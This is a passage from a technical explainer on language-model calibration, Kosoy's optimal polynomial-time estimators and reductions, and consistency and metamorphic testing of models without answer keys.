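More than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics, using models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, supported the predictions. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and size made little difference. Many models with further training were overconfident. In one family, the base model and a version trained on example conversations were better calibrated than a version trained on preferences. Models were also better calibrated when a small trained add-on could accurately predict their distribution of answers from the question alone.

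Step-by-step reasoning made base models underconfident on school mathematics. The most common answer was almost always right but made up much less than 100% of the sampled answers. A change of format can therefore improve accuracy while damaging calibration.

The theory also applies only to questions like those in the training data, so it doesn't predict calibration on a test built from common human misconceptions. It covers confidence measured by repeated sampling, not the percentage a model states when asked how sure it is.

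Questions with several correct answers show the merging problem in practice. If someone asks for a country that borders France, a model may divide its answers among Spain, Italy and Germany. The largest share is then small, although every answer is right. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) finds that accuracy rises and confidence falls as the number of correct answers grows, which leaves models severely miscalibrated. Its method of adding up the probabilities of several likely answers improved calibration.

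### Rewordings and answer formats

If a model gives the same answer with the same confidence to every reworded question, its calibration carries over exactly. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) requires a consistent model to have equal confidence across equivalent wordings. But differing confidence doesn't prove miscalibration, since the graded and fifty-fifty weather forecasters give different probabilities for the same days and both are calibrated.

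A method that gives equal confidence to equivalent answers may still fail to tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated a method that knows how hard each question is but ignores the answer. Its calibration error was only 0.01 and its confidence was perfectly stable across equivalent answers, yet it gave right and wrong answers to the same question equal confidence. Tests of ten real methods on 11 language models showed a milder form of this problem. Most methods gave similar confidence when the wording of the prompt or answer changed, but they were poor at distinguishing answers with different meanings.

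The text around a question can affect a model's confidence more than the question's wording does. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each model's answer fixed, changed only the text before it, and computed the probability the model gave the answer's tokens. Across five open models and four sets of questions, this probability averaged 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

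The average calibration error was 0.31 in both cases, but the direction of the error differed. Confidence was too low after the bare question in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, and too high after the original prompt in all 20. Kim and Kang also compared token probabilities with the percentages that the models stated. The preceding text changed which of the two was better calibrated in eight of the 20 combinations.

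Attribution also affects confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds that a model is more confident in an answer presented as its own than in the same answer presented as the user's, though the answer is equally likely to be right in both cases.

Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, found that equivalent prompts may produce very different distributions of answers, and that sampling answers to several paraphrases improved calibration without reducing accuracy. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) reports that its calibrated probabilities mostly stayed stable under paraphrasing but were less stable when the same pieces of evidence were reordered, a weakness that testing only paraphrases would not have revealed.

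The best way to measure confidence also depends on the format. *CritiCal* (2025) tests five models and finds that on open questions, a model's stated uncertainty about the question is better calibrated than its stated confidence in its answer. On multiple-choice questions, stated confidence is better calibrated. For open questions, *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) finds that frequencies among sampled answers outperform stated confidence in five commercial models.

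Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. The proof of this guarantee assumes that the calibration and test questions come from the same distribution. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) points out that this assumption still holds if a language model rewords all the questions in the same way, so the guarantee still applies. If users reword their questions only after calibration, the guarantee requires further conditions.

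### Subjects and difficulty

A change of subject alters the mix of questions, so calibration errors that cancelled before may no longer cancel. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) looked for such errors without naming groups in advance. Their method learns which inputs have similar calibration errors, then averages the gap between outcome and confidence over each neighbourhood of similar inputs. In a simulation where three groups had known errors that cancelled overall, its estimates correlated at 0.95 with the true errors.

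The method was then applied to 12 language models on four benchmarks. Many model-benchmark pairs were overconfident in some regions and underconfident in others, which an overall score did not show. Other pairs had roughly the same error everywhere. Correcting confidence region by region helped most where the errors varied most. It reduced errors that remained after standard methods, which make the same adjustment to all answers with the same stated confidence.

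Calibration also varies with difficulty. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) found that commercial models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. A test that mixes easy and hard questions could therefore make a model look calibrated even if it is overconfident on the hard ones, where people most need a warning.

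Some newer models seem less sensitive to the subject. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) tests how well models put the likelihood of an event into words. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for calibration, and changing the subject hardly affected its score. Most other models were poorly calibrated, and the subject affected their scores in no consistent pattern. No model, including GPT-5.4, scored above 0.40 when asked to describe how uncertain an estimate was.

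Researchers have used multicalibration to correct such errors since at least *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024). *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies it to models that pick the better of two answers. If a judge favoured long answers, for instance, the method could group pairs with a large difference in length and correct the judge's confidence on that group. On five benchmarks, the correction reduced known biases and made the judges more accurate.

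These corrections still need questions with known answers from the new subject or a similar one. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) calls this the most significant limitation of all such methods. It tries to reduce the problem by grouping answers by signs in the model's written reasoning as well as by topic. For example, a chemistry question that is harmless in a trivia quiz may be dangerous in a home project, but reasoning that mentions possible misuse is a warning in both. The same questions about the reasoning were useful on every dataset in its experiments, which suggests that these groups carry over better than topics do.

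## Does being the best feasible predictor carry over?

A calibrated predictor can still do much worse than its computing time allows. A stronger guarantee is that no other predictor with the same resources does noticeably better. This stronger guarantee can fail to carry over even when the translation is correct and leaves the predictor's score unchanged, because the new question may be easier for other predictors.

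The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2016 announcement, *New paper*, introduced Vanessa Kosoy's theory of such predictors. College Publications lists a later version by Kosoy and Alexander Appel.

### Probabilities for questions with definite answers

Suppose someone sees the number 7614829 on a licence plate and has a few seconds to say how likely it is to be prime. The answer isn't random, but a probability still makes sense for someone who can't work it out in time. About one in 16 numbers of this size is prime, so a first estimate is 6%. The number isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which raises the estimate to 24%. Finding that no prime below 100 divides it raises the estimate to 52%. With more time, the person could find that 7614829 = 271 × 28,099, and the probability would drop to 0.

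Kosoy treats limited time much like limited information. If a predictor sees only part of each question, it gets the best expected Brier score by stating the average answer among all questions that look the same to it. Limited time doesn't divide questions into groups this way, so Kosoy defines the best estimate by its score.

A task has a distribution over questions for each size k. An efficient algorithm P is an optimal polynomial-time estimator if, for every efficient algorithm Q,

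Brier score of P ≤ Brier score of Q + ε(k),

where ε(k) is negligible. In a strict version of the definition, ε(k) must shrink faster than 1 over any polynomial. Some allowance is necessary because a rival can always store the answers to a finite number of questions. "Efficient" means running in polynomial time, with set limits on random bits and on advice, which is extra information that depends only on the question's size.

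The licence plate is only an informal illustration, because polynomial-time tests for primes exist and an optimal estimator in this sense would give the right answer. A formal version would need a tighter limit on computing time.

### A translation that hides the answer

A one-way function f is quick to compute but infeasible to invert. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but a standard candidate is modular exponentiation, whose inverse is the discrete logarithm. In a toy version, f(x) is the remainder when we divide 3ˣ by 17. If x is 11, or 1011 in binary, f(x) is 7.

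In Task B, the predictor gets two random bit strings, x and y, and must predict whether the number of places where both have a 1 is odd or even. For 1011 and 1101 there are two such places, so the answer is "even". Task A is the same, except that the predictor gets f(x) instead of x, so in this example it gets 7 and 1101. When the prime is 17, it could look up x in a short table, but no such table is feasible for a prime with hundreds of digits.

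Anyone can solve B by counting, for a Brier score of 0. In A, the best feasible strategy is to answer 0.5 every time, for a score of 0.25:

1. Suppose an efficient algorithm scored 0.24. We could turn its probabilities into guesses by tossing a coin with the stated bias. The guesses would be wrong at most √0.24 of the time, or about 49%.
2. The Goldreich–Levin theorem turns any efficient guesser that beats 50% by a noticeable margin into an efficient method for finding x from f(x).
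3. No such method exists if f is one-way.

The theorem extends the self-corrector for linear functions. To find the third bit of x, we pick a random string r, flip its third bit, and compare the guesses for the two strings. The correct answers differ exactly when the third bit of x is 1. A majority vote over many choices of r is enough if more than 75% of the guesses for that x are right. For smaller margins, Goldreich and Levin's method produces a list of candidates for x, which we can check by computing f.

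B now reduces to A if we replace x with f(x) and keep y. This reduction is perfect by the standards of ordinary average-case reductions, since it preserves every answer and has a domination constant of 1. The constant is 1 because f is one-to-one, which gives the translated questions exactly A's distribution. But the composed predictor always answers 0.5, so it scores 0.25 on a task where a score of 0 was achievable. It is still calibrated, because the correct answer is "odd" almost exactly half the time.

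Levin's condition limits how much a predictor's own error can grow. Here that error doesn't grow at all, but the best feasible score changes. A predictor with unlimited time would score just as well after the translation, since it could recover x from f(x).

### Reductions that preserve the best predictor

Kosoy's solution is a stricter kind of reduction, the precise strict pseudo-invertible reduction. It has to meet three conditions, each up to a negligible error:

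- Translated B questions have the same distribution as A questions.
- The translation preserves the correct answer.
- Given a translated question, an efficient algorithm can sample the originals behind it, with the relative probabilities they have in B.

The sampling condition can be met without finding the particular question that was asked. Suppose each question in B gives two random numbers modulo N, and the task is to decide whether their sum has a property that is hard to check. The matching question in A gives only the sum. Many pairs have that sum, and nobody can tell which one was used, but we can sample a suitable pair by choosing the first number at random and subtracting it from the sum to get the second. In the parity example, by contrast, each f(x) comes from only one x, so sampling an original would mean inverting f.

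To see why the conditions are enough, suppose P is optimal for A and the composed predictor scores 0.20 on B, but some efficient algorithm Q scores 0.15 on B.

1. Translated questions have A's distribution and the same answers, so P also scores 0.20 on A.
2. We build a new predictor for A. It receives an A question, samples an original, and returns Q's answer to that original.
3. The sampled originals have B's distribution and the same correct answers as the A questions, so the new predictor scores 0.15 on A.
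4. The new predictor is efficient, which contradicts the assumption that P is optimal.

In the parity example, Q counts the shared 1s, and the argument breaks down when we need an x to give it.

The doubled strings from Levin's theory fail for a different reason, which is that they almost never occur in A.

| Translation | Same distribution | Same answer | Originals easy to sample | Best predictor carries over |
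|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two numbers to their sum | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| x to f(x) | yes | yes | no | no |
| String to doubled string | no | yes | yes | no |

A translation can also make random choices and be right only on average. Suppose B is to find the share of numbers in a long random list that have the hard property. We can pick one number from the list at random and query A on whether it has the property. A single answer is a poor estimate of the share, but the average over many picks is close to it. The forum post *stability of optimal predictor schemes under a broader class of reductions* defines reductions of this kind, whose answers are right on average but may vary widely.

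Kosoy proves that averaging an optimal estimator's answers over m random translations gives an optimal estimator for B, provided m grows fast enough with the size of the question. Choosing the translations at random adds an average error of at most 1/√m, which is 0.01 for 10,000 translations. The sampling condition still applies, and in this example we can meet it by putting the given number in a random place on a list and filling the other places with random numbers.

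### A different mix of questions

The translated questions can have a different distribution from A's questions if an efficient algorithm can compute the factor by which each question's probability changes, and if this factor never exceeds some fixed limit.

Levin's condition limits the factor but doesn't require anyone to compute it, which isn't enough here. Suppose we keep only the A questions in the parity task whose answer is "odd". Each becomes about twice as likely, so the domination constant is about 2. Always answering "odd" then scores 0, while the old optimal estimator answers 0.5 and scores 0.25. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because computing the factor for a question (2 or 0) would require knowing its answer.

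When the factor is computable, a rival that did better on the new mix would also let us improve on the old one. We could use the rival on questions that have become more common and P on the rest, as long as we can tell which questions are which.

The guarantee becomes weaker when the new task covers only a small part of the old one. If the new task keeps a share α of the questions, the permitted gap between P and its best rival grows by a factor of 1/α. A gap of 0.001 on the whole task could become 0.1 on 1% of the questions.

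### Why the estimates behave like probabilities

Optimal estimators are calibrated, because correcting a miscalibrated one would lower its Brier score. If no efficient correction can lower the score by more than ε, then any group of similar forecasts covering a share α of the questions has an average error of at most √(ε/α). For ε = 0.0001, the bound is 0.02 for a quarter of the questions and 0.1 for 1% of them.

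The same argument works for any group of questions that an efficient algorithm can recognise. An optimal estimator is therefore multicalibrated across all such groups that are not too rare. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues require this only for a chosen family of groups, a much weaker requirement that a training algorithm can meet.

Kosoy also proves counterparts of the usual rules for expected values. A weighted sum of optimal estimators is optimal for the same weighted sum of answers. The rule for products requires independence. Suppose an examiner draws two separate questions from the parity task and asks for the probability that both answers are "odd". The best estimate for each is 0.5, and the product, 0.25, is optimal for the pair. If the examiner asks the same question twice, both answers are "odd" half the time, so 0.25 is wrong.

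The product theorem assumes that efficient algorithms can generate questions of the first kind, and questions of the second kind together with their answers. The examiner can do both by choosing x and y, counting the shared 1s and computing f(x), even though no examinee can answer the resulting question. Under this assumption, learning the answer to the second question doesn't help a predictor answer the first, because the predictor could have generated similar pairs of questions and answers itself.

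We can estimate a conditional probability by dividing the estimate for the event and the condition both holding by the estimate for the condition. This divides the permitted error by the condition's probability, so the error can be 100 times larger for a condition that holds 1% of the time.

Two optimal estimators for the same task must also nearly agree on most questions. Suppose one always outputs 0.4 and the other always outputs 0.6. Whatever the answers are, a predictor that always outputs 0.5 has a Brier score 0.01 below the average of their two scores, so at least one of them isn't optimal. More generally, if no efficient predictor beats either estimator by more than ε, the average squared difference between them is at most 4ε.

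This agreement can extend to questions with a false premise. If no efficient algorithm can confidently recognise when a condition fails, then two estimators that are optimal where it holds must also nearly agree where it fails. The theory therefore gives stable answers to some "what if" questions that formal logic can't handle, because in formal logic a false premise implies everything.

These properties allow optimal estimators to replace expected values that would take too long to compute. The forum post *implementing cdt with optimal predictor systems* applies these estimators to games between players with limited computing power, each of whom has a model of the others. The players follow causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by the consequences it would cause, and use an optimal predictor to estimate the expected utility of each action.

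### When an optimal estimator exists

With enough advice, every task has an optimal estimator. The advice specifies the best short program for each question size and time limit. However, that advice may be impossible to compute.

If an efficient algorithm can generate questions together with their answers, as the examiner does, Kosoy gives an explicit method:

1. Generate a sample of questions and answers.
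2. Run every program up to a certain length on the sample, stopping each at the time limit.
3. Use the program with the lowest average squared error to answer the actual question.

This is ordinary machine learning with all short programs as candidates. MIRI says the theory focuses more on computational efficiency than logical induction, another approach to uncertainty about mathematical facts. But an algorithm that is efficient in theory can be useless in practice. With a time limit of a million steps, this one would test about a million programs on 722 examples. Those programs would be at most 19 bits long, which is less than three characters of text, and almost any useful program is far longer.

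The method's error bound is also weak, because it applies only to the average gap between the estimator and its best rival over many time limits. The gap at any particular time limit may be large. The average gives the range from a thousand to a million steps as much weight as the range from a million to a trillion.

Some tasks have no optimal estimator that works without advice. Suppose all questions of a given size have the same yes-or-no answer, but that answer is hard to compute. At each size, either "always yes" or "always no" gets a perfect score. An optimal estimator would have to do nearly as well as both at every size, so it would have to be almost perfect. No efficient algorithm can do that, because the answers are hard to compute.

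Pseudo-invertible reductions let Kosoy settle some existence questions for many tasks at once. She constructs a universal task to which every NP problem with an efficiently samplable distribution reduces. Each universal question contains the original question, a program that generates such questions, a program that defines the answer, and a time limit. We can easily sample the original question by copying it from the universal one. If the universal task has an optimal estimator, then so does every task in the class. As with bounded halting, the domination constant grows exponentially with the length of the programs.

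The universal task has an optimal estimator if the advice can grow logarithmically with the question's size and the time limit. It probably has none without advice, since such an estimator would give surprisingly fast algorithms for some NP problems. Kosoy left open whether a fixed amount of advice is enough.

### Judging an actual predictor

Optimality describes what happens as questions grow, so it implies nothing about questions of any particular size. An algorithm that answers 0.5 to every question shorter than a billion bits can still be optimal. The theory also measures error only by squared differences. It doesn't cover reductions that combine the answers to several questions, except for averaging over random translations.

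It also doesn't offer a way to confirm that a trained model is optimal. Suppose a model answers 0.5 to every question in a test and scores 0.25. It may have reached the limit of what is feasible, as in the parity task, or it may have missed a simple pattern. Its answers are identical and calibrated in both cases. An evaluator can show that the model isn't optimal by finding a better predictor, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the model is optimal.

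It is sometimes easy to find a better predictor, and the proof about pseudo-invertible reductions suggests how. Zhang and colleagues found that language models did better on 3-SAT formulas than on the vertex cover questions made from them. We can quickly turn the networks in those questions back into formulas. Each triangle represents a condition, and each link between triangles joins two alternatives that contradict each other, so we can assign one variable to each group of alternatives connected by these links. The variable names may differ from the original ones, but this doesn't matter for randomly generated formulas. A program that translated each network back and gave the model the formula would therefore be more accurate than the model's direct answers about the network, while using only a little extra computing.

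## Can agreement between answers show that they are right, without an answer key?

Suppose a language model answers "yes" when asked whether a 3-SAT formula has a solution, but "no" to the vertex cover question made from that formula. Both questions have the same correct answer, so at least one of the model's answers is wrong, and we know this without solving either question. If the two answers had matched, we would have learned much less, because both could be wrong.

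### What a conflict proves

Say we ask a model 1,000 pairs of equivalent questions and it gives conflicting answers to 200 of the pairs. Each conflicting pair contains at least one wrong answer, so at least 200 of the 2,000 answers (10%) are wrong. In general, if a predictor gives conflicting answers to a fraction d of the pairs, its average error rate over both versions is at least d/2. The error rate is exactly d/2 if each conflicting pair contains one right answer and all the matching answers are right.

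If we ask a model more than two versions of a question, the number of wrong answers is at least the number outside the largest group that agrees. For example, if it dates a treaty to 1648 in three wordings, 1646 in a fourth and 1659 in a fifth, at least two of its answers are wrong. Similarly, if two numerical estimates of the same quantity differ by g, their average absolute error is at least g/2.

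Agreement between answers does not put an upper limit on a model's error rate. A model that answers "yes" to everything never contradicts itself on equivalent questions, but it is wrong whenever the answer is "no". We could catch this model by asking both whether a formula has a solution and whether it has none, since one of the two answers must be "no". But a model that gets every answer backwards would pass both checks. Agreement is good evidence of correctness only if nearly all the wrong ways of answering would fail the checks.

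### A rule that few functions obey

Linear functions have such a rule. The self-corrector for multiplication by 37 modulo 100 needs a program P that is right on most inputs, and we can establish this with almost no answer key. We pick two random inputs x and y and check whether P(x + y) = P(x) + P(y).

Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld proved in 1990 that a program that nearly always passes this test must be close to a linear function. If the check fails with a probability δ below 2/9, then P agrees with some linear function on at least a fraction 1 − 2δ of inputs. For δ below 1/6, the proof is short:

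1. For each x, compute P(x + r) − P(r) for every r, and let g(x) be the most common result. This is the value that self-correction would return.
2. Take random r and s. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, P(x + r) + P(s) and P(x + s) + P(r) both equal P(x + r + s). In that case, r and s give the same result in step 1. So g(x) must be the result for at least a fraction 1 − 2δ of all r.
3. For any x and y, the differences P(x + y + r) − P(r), P(x + y + r) − P(y + r) and P(y + r) − P(r) therefore equal g(x + y), g(x) and g(y), each with at most a fraction 2δ of exceptions. If 6δ is below 1, some r makes all three equations true. The first difference is the sum of the other two, so g(x + y) = g(x) + g(y), and g is linear.
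4. If P(x) differs from g(x), then x fails the check with more than half of all r. The check fails only a fraction δ of the time overall, so this can be true of at most a fraction 2δ of inputs.

If δ were 1% or more, P would pass 300 checks in a row less than 5% of the time. So after 300 passes, we can be fairly confident that P agrees with a linear function on at least 98% of inputs.

A program can pass this test and still compute the wrong linear function. A program that always returns 0 passes every check, because 0 + 0 = 0, yet it gives the wrong product for 99 of the 100 inputs. The test accepts all 100 linear functions modulo 100, one for each multiplier from 0 to 99.

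To single out the right multiplier, we can also check that P(x + 1) − P(x) = 37 for random x, which requires knowing only one answer in advance, 37 × 1 = 37. If P multiplies by some number a on 98% of inputs, this difference equals a for at least 96% of all x, so P fails the check at least that often when a is not 37.

The test works because few functions satisfy the rule. Of the 10²⁰⁰ functions from the numbers 0 to 99 to themselves, only 100 are linear. Agreement between paraphrases is a far weaker requirement. If we ask 1,000 yes-or-no questions in ten wordings each, 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sets of answers are consistent across wordings, and only one of them is entirely correct.

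### Checking a single answer

The linearity test shows how often a program is right, but not whether it is right on a particular input. To check individual outputs, Blum and Sampath Kannan introduced program checkers in the late 1980s. A checker examines one output and may run the program on more inputs. It should almost always reject a wrong output, and it should accept the output of a program that is right on every input.

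One example is a program that decides whether two networks, G and H, are identical apart from the names of their nodes. Suppose it answers that they are different. To test this answer, the checker repeatedly tosses a coin to pick G or H, renames the chosen network's nodes at random, and asks the program whether the result is the same network as G. If G and H really are different, a correct program answers "yes" exactly when the coin picked G. If they are identical, the renamed network gives no information about the coin toss, so the program can only guess, and it would guess right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. Consistent answers are therefore strong evidence that the original answer was right, even though the checker cannot compare the networks itself.

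A checker needs a trick of this kind for each problem, and none is known for most questions people ask language models.

### Agreement between separately trained models

Another approach compares two models' answers to the same question. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of image classifiers that differed only in random choices, such as the order of the training examples. They then measured how often each pair disagreed on new, unlabeled pictures. The disagreement rate was close to ε, the error rate of each classifier. It could have been anywhere from 0, if the two made the same mistakes, to 2ε, if they were never wrong on the same picture.

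In one experiment on small photographs in ten classes, networks trained on separate data had an average error rate of 33.6% and disagreed on 34.8% of pictures. Networks trained on the same data, with only their starting weights different, had an error rate of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of pictures.

Jiang and colleagues prove that the two rates are equal, on average over the random choices in training, if the networks are calibrated as a group. This means that when 80% of all the networks that training could produce call a picture a cat, it is a cat 80% of the time. Take the pictures that 80% of the networks call a cat and 20% call a dog:

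- Two random networks disagree if one says "cat" and the other "dog", which has a probability of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%.
- By calibration, 80% of these pictures show cats, and a random network is wrong about 20% of those. The other 20% show dogs, and it is wrong about 80% of those. Its error rate is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%.

The same calculation works for every other split of the votes, so the result holds for all the pictures together. If calibration is only approximate, the gap between the two rates is at most the calibration error, as Jiang and colleagues define it. For the networks trained on separate data, this bound was 4.4 percentage points and the actual gap was 1.2.

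The weak point is the assumption of calibration. If every network learned the same mistake from mislabelled data, they would agree perfectly and be wrong. They would also be badly calibrated, but we would need labels to find this out. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, call the method circular because anyone who has the labels to check calibration can measure the error rate directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but suggest that calibration may be a safe assumption when the new pictures resemble the training data.

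Kirsch and Gal tested that suggestion with 25 networks. Calibration became worse as they included pictures on which the networks disagreed more, even when the pictures came from the same source as the training data. It was worse still on pictures from a different source. So the theorem's bound is weakest where an evaluator most needs an estimate. The error rate still rose almost linearly with disagreement, which calibration doesn't explain. Disagreement may therefore help rank sets of pictures by difficulty, even where it is a poor estimate of the error rate.

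The theorem also covers a single model whose answers we sample at random. For a language model, two sampled answers to the same question would disagree as often as a sampled answer is wrong. But the theorem requires the model to be calibrated for every possible answer, and Nakkiran and colleagues measured the calibration of language models only for the most common answer.

### Metamorphic testing

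Software engineers faced the same difficulty long before language models. They call it the oracle problem, where an oracle is a way to tell whether an output is right. For example, it is hard to confirm that a program has found the shortest route through a large road network. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed building new tests from old ones whose results looked correct.

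The original test is now called the source input, and a test derived from it is a follow-up input. A metamorphic relation is a rule for how the correct outputs must be related. On two-way roads, for instance, the shortest distance from a to c must equal the shortest distance from c to a. Chen and colleagues give a faulty route program that breaks this rule on a small network, which reveals the error even though nobody has worked out the shortest route.

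A program checker stops once it has verified an output, while a tester using metamorphic testing assumes that the program still contains a fault and chooses new inputs likely to reveal it. One of the paper's examples is a program that searches the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 by repeatedly halving it. A mistake in one line makes it skip an entry after each move to the right. It finds 25 correctly but reports that the neighbouring entries, 18 and 40, are not in the list.

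The sine function is a common textbook example, with the relation sin(x) = sin(π − x). Suppose a program computes the sine as x − x³/6 + x⁵/120, which is accurate only for small x. A tester without a table of sines can proceed as follows:

1. Run the source input, x = 0.5. The program returns 0.479.
2. Run the follow-up input, π − 0.5 ≈ 2.642. The program returns 0.641.
3. Compare the two. They should be equal, so at least one is wrong.

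The comparison doesn't reveal which one. (It is the follow-up, since the sine of 0.5 is 0.479.)

A faulty program can pass this test for every input. One that computes 4x(π − x)/π² gives the same value for x and π − x, but incorrectly returns 0.535 for x = 0.5. We can detect the error with another relation: the squares of sin(x) and sin(π/2 − x) must add up to 1, and for this program they add up to 1.094. A program that returns the sine with the wrong sign satisfies both relations. To rule it out, we need at least one known value, such as sin(π/2) = 1, just as the linearity test needed 37 × 1 = 37.

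### Half a million tests of language models

The oracle problem is severe for language models, because people ask them about almost anything and many questions have several acceptable answers. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, searched 1,024 papers and collected 191 metamorphic relations for 24 language tasks. Most require the answer to stay the same after an edit such as a paraphrase, a typing error or an added irrelevant sentence, while others require it to change, for example when someone inserts "not".

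They implemented 36 of the relations and ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, none of which is recent. The tests covered four tasks: answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating how positive a text is, and naming the relation between two people or things.

On average, 18% of the tests violated the relation. The rate was 14% for GPT-4, 18% for Llama and 21% for Hermes. It varied much more between relations, from almost 0% to 80%. The 80% came from tests that swapped two things with a one-sided relationship, such as a parent and a child. After the swap, the model should have named the opposite relationship.

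Random variation in the models' answers explains some of the violations. Cho and colleagues repeated all 99,099 failed tests until they had ten runs of each. Only 28% failed in all ten, though 62% failed in at least six.

These experiments also show that passing a test is only weak evidence that the answer is right. The source questions came from datasets with known answers, so Cho and colleagues could compare the two kinds of test. In about 27% of all tests, the model passed although its source answer was wrong. We can also calculate from their figures how often the source answer was wrong after a pass and after a violation.

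| Task | Tests violating the relation | Source answer wrong after a pass | Source answer wrong after a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 12% | 24% | 25% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 17% | 28% | 32% |
| Rating how positive a text is | 25% | 18% | 19% |
| Naming a relation | 32% | 86% | 88% |

Within each task, the source answer was wrong almost as often after a pass as after a violation. (The figures for naming relations are so high partly because several names can be right and the dataset lists only one.) A model that misreads a passage will usually misread it again after a small change. When the answers conflict, the source answer is often right and the answer to the altered question is wrong.

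In about 11% of tests, the relation failed although the source answer was right. Cho and colleagues present these failures as faults that labelled data misses, which is true if the labels are used only to grade the source answer. But when the relation requires the same answer to both questions, the source question's label could also grade the follow-up answer. The advantage of metamorphic testing is that it works on questions nobody has labelled.

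### Chess engines, forecasts and bail decisions

Labels are hardest to get when a system is better at its task than the people who would write them. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any human. The engine rates each position from −1 (a loss for the player to move) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (a win). Few people can tell whether a rating of 0.3 is right, but a beginner can see that some pairs of positions must have the same rating.

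The researchers compared ratings before and after four kinds of change. They rotated or reflected the board, swapped the two players' positions, played the only legal move, or played the move Leela recommended. The table gives the share of positions for which the ratings differed by more than 0.1 and by more than 0.5, which is half the distance between a draw and a win.

| Change | Positions tested | Differ by more than 0.1 | Differ by more than 0.5 |
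|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect the board | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Play the recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swap the players' positions | 400,000 | 0.07% | below 0.01% |

Large conflicts are rare but can be serious. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%, because the move allowed White to force checkmate. Searching eight times as many positions reduced the number of conflicts only by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

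The conflict rate also depends on how the tester chooses positions. Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies the positions that have caused the largest conflicts so far. It found up to nine times as many large conflicts as random sampling. So a low rate on random positions doesn't mean a player can safely rely on the engine against an opponent who is looking for its mistakes.

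An engine could easily be made to pass one of these checks, the mirror test, by having it rate both a position and its mirror image and report the average. If the two ratings differ by g, averaging lowers their mean squared error by g²/4. But the new engine passes the test whatever its remaining errors are, so the test can no longer detect them.

Prompting a language model to satisfy one check had a similarly narrow effect. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 for forecasts and checked them against the laws of probability and other rules. The rate of large violations ranged from 11% for an event and its opposite to 59% for Bayes' rule. They then told the model to work out the opposite question and answer both together. Large violations for opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those for paraphrases rose from 13 to 18 of 104 questions. That rise is too small to show that the prompt did harm,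 but there was no sign that the improvement spread to other checks.

In law, experts may disagree about the right decision but still agree that one case is worse than another. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 suspects and asked whether to grant bail, then made each record better or worse. For 78 suspects (5%), the model refused bail at first but granted it when the record was worse. This rate is lower than in the forecasting tests, probably because each record had only a few entries, so a model can apply a simple rule. The rule need not be a good one, since a judge who refused bail to everyone would have a violation rate of zero.

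They also tested a smaller model that predicts whether a case involves a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed its prediction. Rewording the fact the model weighted most heavily reversed half of its "no violation" predictions, but only 7% of its "violation" predictions.

### When the relation does not hold

A conflict proves an error only if the relation holds for the inputs being tested. On one-way streets, the distance from a to c can differ from the distance from c to a, so the relation Chen and colleagues used would mark a correct program as wrong. Rotating a chessboard changes the game if there are pawns, which move in only one direction, or if a player may still castle. Fluri and colleagues therefore rotated only boards without pawns or castling rights. Even the check on recommended moves needs some tolerance, since a rating can correctly become a little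 more certain as the game nears its end.

Testers can state such conditions exactly in chess and mathematics, but rarely in ordinary language. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, defines a metamorphic relation as a necessary property of a correct system, so that any violation indicates a fault. In its example, replacing "The movie is good" with "The movie is excellent" should leave the label "positive" unchanged. Cho and colleagues treat relations between texts more as guidelines. They point out that changing "great" to "superb" may properly raise the score if a system rates sentiment on a numerical scale. The same substitution can therefore be a valid test for one system but not for another.

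Cho and colleagues read more than 900 of the violations they found and judged 62% to be real faults. The other 38% were false alarms, most often because the altered text had changed too much or too little. One misspelling, for example, turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile. Other false alarms occurred because the program that compared the answers treated equivalent ones as different. It did not match different ways of saying that the answer was unknown, and it counted "son" and "successor" as a conflict, though both can describe how one king was related to another.

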